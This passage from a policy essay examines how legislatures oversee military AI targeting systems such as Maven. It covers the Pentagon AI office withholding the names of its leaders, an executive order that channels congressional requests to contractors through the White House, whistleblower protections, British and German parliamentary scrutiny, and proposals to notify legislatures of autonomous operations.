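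The objection applies even less to campaigns in which the United States has time. US forces chose many of their targets in Iran months beforehand, and competition with China did not force them to skip checking a recent photograph.

### What the Pentagon's AI office stopped publishing

While Congress was considering new duties, the office responsible for Maven became harder to follow. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found in late November that the office's redesigned website named only two leaders, Cameron Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes, while earlier versions had also listed other posts and the people in them.

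Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who runs the Maven program. Colonel Molly Solsbury's appointment to lead it became public only in August, but an anonymous source told Vincent that she no longer held the post and that several other senior posts were empty. The department has not explained why it removed the names.

There are innocent explanations. The office was being reorganised, and an army at war may not want its enemy to know which colonel runs its targeting software. But Stanley is a more obvious target than a program director, and the site still names him. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, accepted that reorganisations are normal but told Vincent that the identity of Maven's director "isn't a minor detail".

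When a program's director is not publicly named, a cleared committee can still ask for the name in private. The omission is a greater problem for journalists, researchers and soldiers who find a fault and want to know whom to tell. It also makes it harder to hold directors accountable later. If Maven has had two or three directors in a year, each can say that a problem began under another, and outsiders will not know which of them to ask.

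### The order to contractors

Congress can also seek information from the companies that build the software. Palantir knows what Maven displayed to its users and what it changed after Minab. On 20 November, less than three weeks after the elections, President Trump made this harder with an executive order, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026). Law firms cite it as Executive Order 14438, but some Democrats in Congress cite it as 14439.

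Under the order, federal contractors and subcontractors must immediately tell the White House and their agency about any congressional request concerning their "communications or work with the executive branch". They must then withhold any communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the president's claim to keep some internal discussions confidential. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) explains that agencies must consider ending the contracts of companies that disobey, or barring those companies from new contracts. The order covers requests already pending and sets no deadline for the White House to decide.

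The White House gives several reasons for the order. CBS News' *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House* reports that the White House, in its fact sheet, accuses some congressional leaders of "harassing private companies that contract with the federal government". According to Mayer Brown, the White House also argues in the order that without it, the government might have to fight the same dispute in court several times and agencies would hesitate to share sensitive information with contractors.

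The last reason has some merit for military AI. Palantir's engineers may see target lists and intelligence, and an agency would not want a nervous company giving these to an uncleared congressional office. But classification rules already forbid that, and the order covers every request about a contractor's government work, secret or not.

How much the order would block depends on how the White House uses it. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* (2026) stresses that the order is about privileged communications and doesn't create a privilege over all contract records. A Justice Department opinion from August limits the privilege for private advisers to confidential communications that concern presidential decisions and involve or reflect contact with the president or his direct advisers. An email between Palantir and the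 White House about the first day's targets might meet that test, but Maven's error rate in snow could hardly do so.

Delay may harm oversight more than refusal does. A committee that asks Palantir whether Maven could have flagged the school may wait months while officials review the company's messages. Palantir would be reluctant to answer before they finish because it could lose its Maven contract, but it could face contempt proceedings if it ignored a subpoena.

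Jamie Raskin and Richard Blumenthal, who are due to chair investigative panels in the new Congress, wrote to Trump on 3 December that the order amounts to criminal witness intimidation. In their letter, published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), they argue persuasively that an administration with a real privilege claim could have asked a court for protection. Their accusation of a crime is more doubtful, because the order requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". No court appears to have ruled on any of this yet.

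An employee can still approach Congress without going through the company. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) notes that federal law still protects staff of defence contractors who report dangers or breaches of law to members or committees. But that law doesn't apply to elements of the intelligence community, which include the NSA and the NGA. Other laws protect some disclosures there, but an engineer working on a triage system would need a lawyer to find out which.

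The public depends on such people more than it should. Stanley's statement about Grok came out because of a lawsuit over gas turbines, and the accounts of Lavender and of the Minab inquiry came from anonymous officials. Outsiders learned something from each that no regular report had included.

### Scrutiny in Britain and Germany

A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems carried out Britain's most thorough parliamentary inquiry into the subject. It took evidence from officers, lawyers, companies and critics for most of a year and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. The committee urged the government to define autonomous weapons, keep AI out of nuclear command and put Parliament at the centre of decisions on these weapons. The government replied two months later and declined to adopt a definition.

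The inquiry gave the public a fuller discussion than most congressional hearings do, but the committee could not force ministers to act. Parliament approves the defence budget in large blocks and has no annual act like the NDAA to which it could add a rule. The House of Commons Defence Committee has no general right to see secret documents. A separate committee sees intelligence material, but it deals mainly with the spy agencies. A British counterpart to Maven could therefore enter service without any member of Parliament seeing its error rate.

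Germany's parliament has more direct control over purchases. The defence ministry has long had to bring any contract above €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee. In 2020 the Social Democrats refused to support arming Germany's leased Heron drones, which delayed the decision past the next election. The committee agreed to arm them in 2022, after a new coalition promised binding conditions for their use.

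The committee's power is real, but its use left German troops without armed drones for another year or more, the kind of delay that commanders worry about. Price is also a poor guide to risk in software. A new missile will exceed the €25 million threshold, but an update that lets an existing system nominate people might cost a fraction of that and never reach the committee.

### Notifying legislatures of autonomous operations

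A proposal from October 2026 would have governments notify their legislatures of autonomous operations. The idea has precedents. The US defense secretary must already tell the defence committees within 48 hours about certain lethal or capture missions outside a declared theatre of active armed conflict. Notice lets the committees ask questions while people still remember the operation and the records still exist, though it doesn't give them a veto.

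The difficulty is the word "autonomous". A Patriot battery that shoots down a missile in auto-fire mode would count, so an army under bombardment might send hundreds of notices about its least controversial weapon. The strikes on Iran, as officials describe them, would not count because people approved the targets, and Israel's use of Lavender would not count either. An army could avoid notifying anyone by having an officer press a button before each strike.

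Notifying legislators of each strike would be of little use at 1,000 targets a day. They would learn more if governments had to notify them when first using a new kind of system, or when letting software take a step that a person used to check. Governments could report the rest as regular totals of nominations, refusals and known errors. The notification rule should cover changes like the one the NGA announced, that Maven would send commanders intelligence no person had handled. A rule limited to autonomous operations would not have required anyone to tell Congress about that change.
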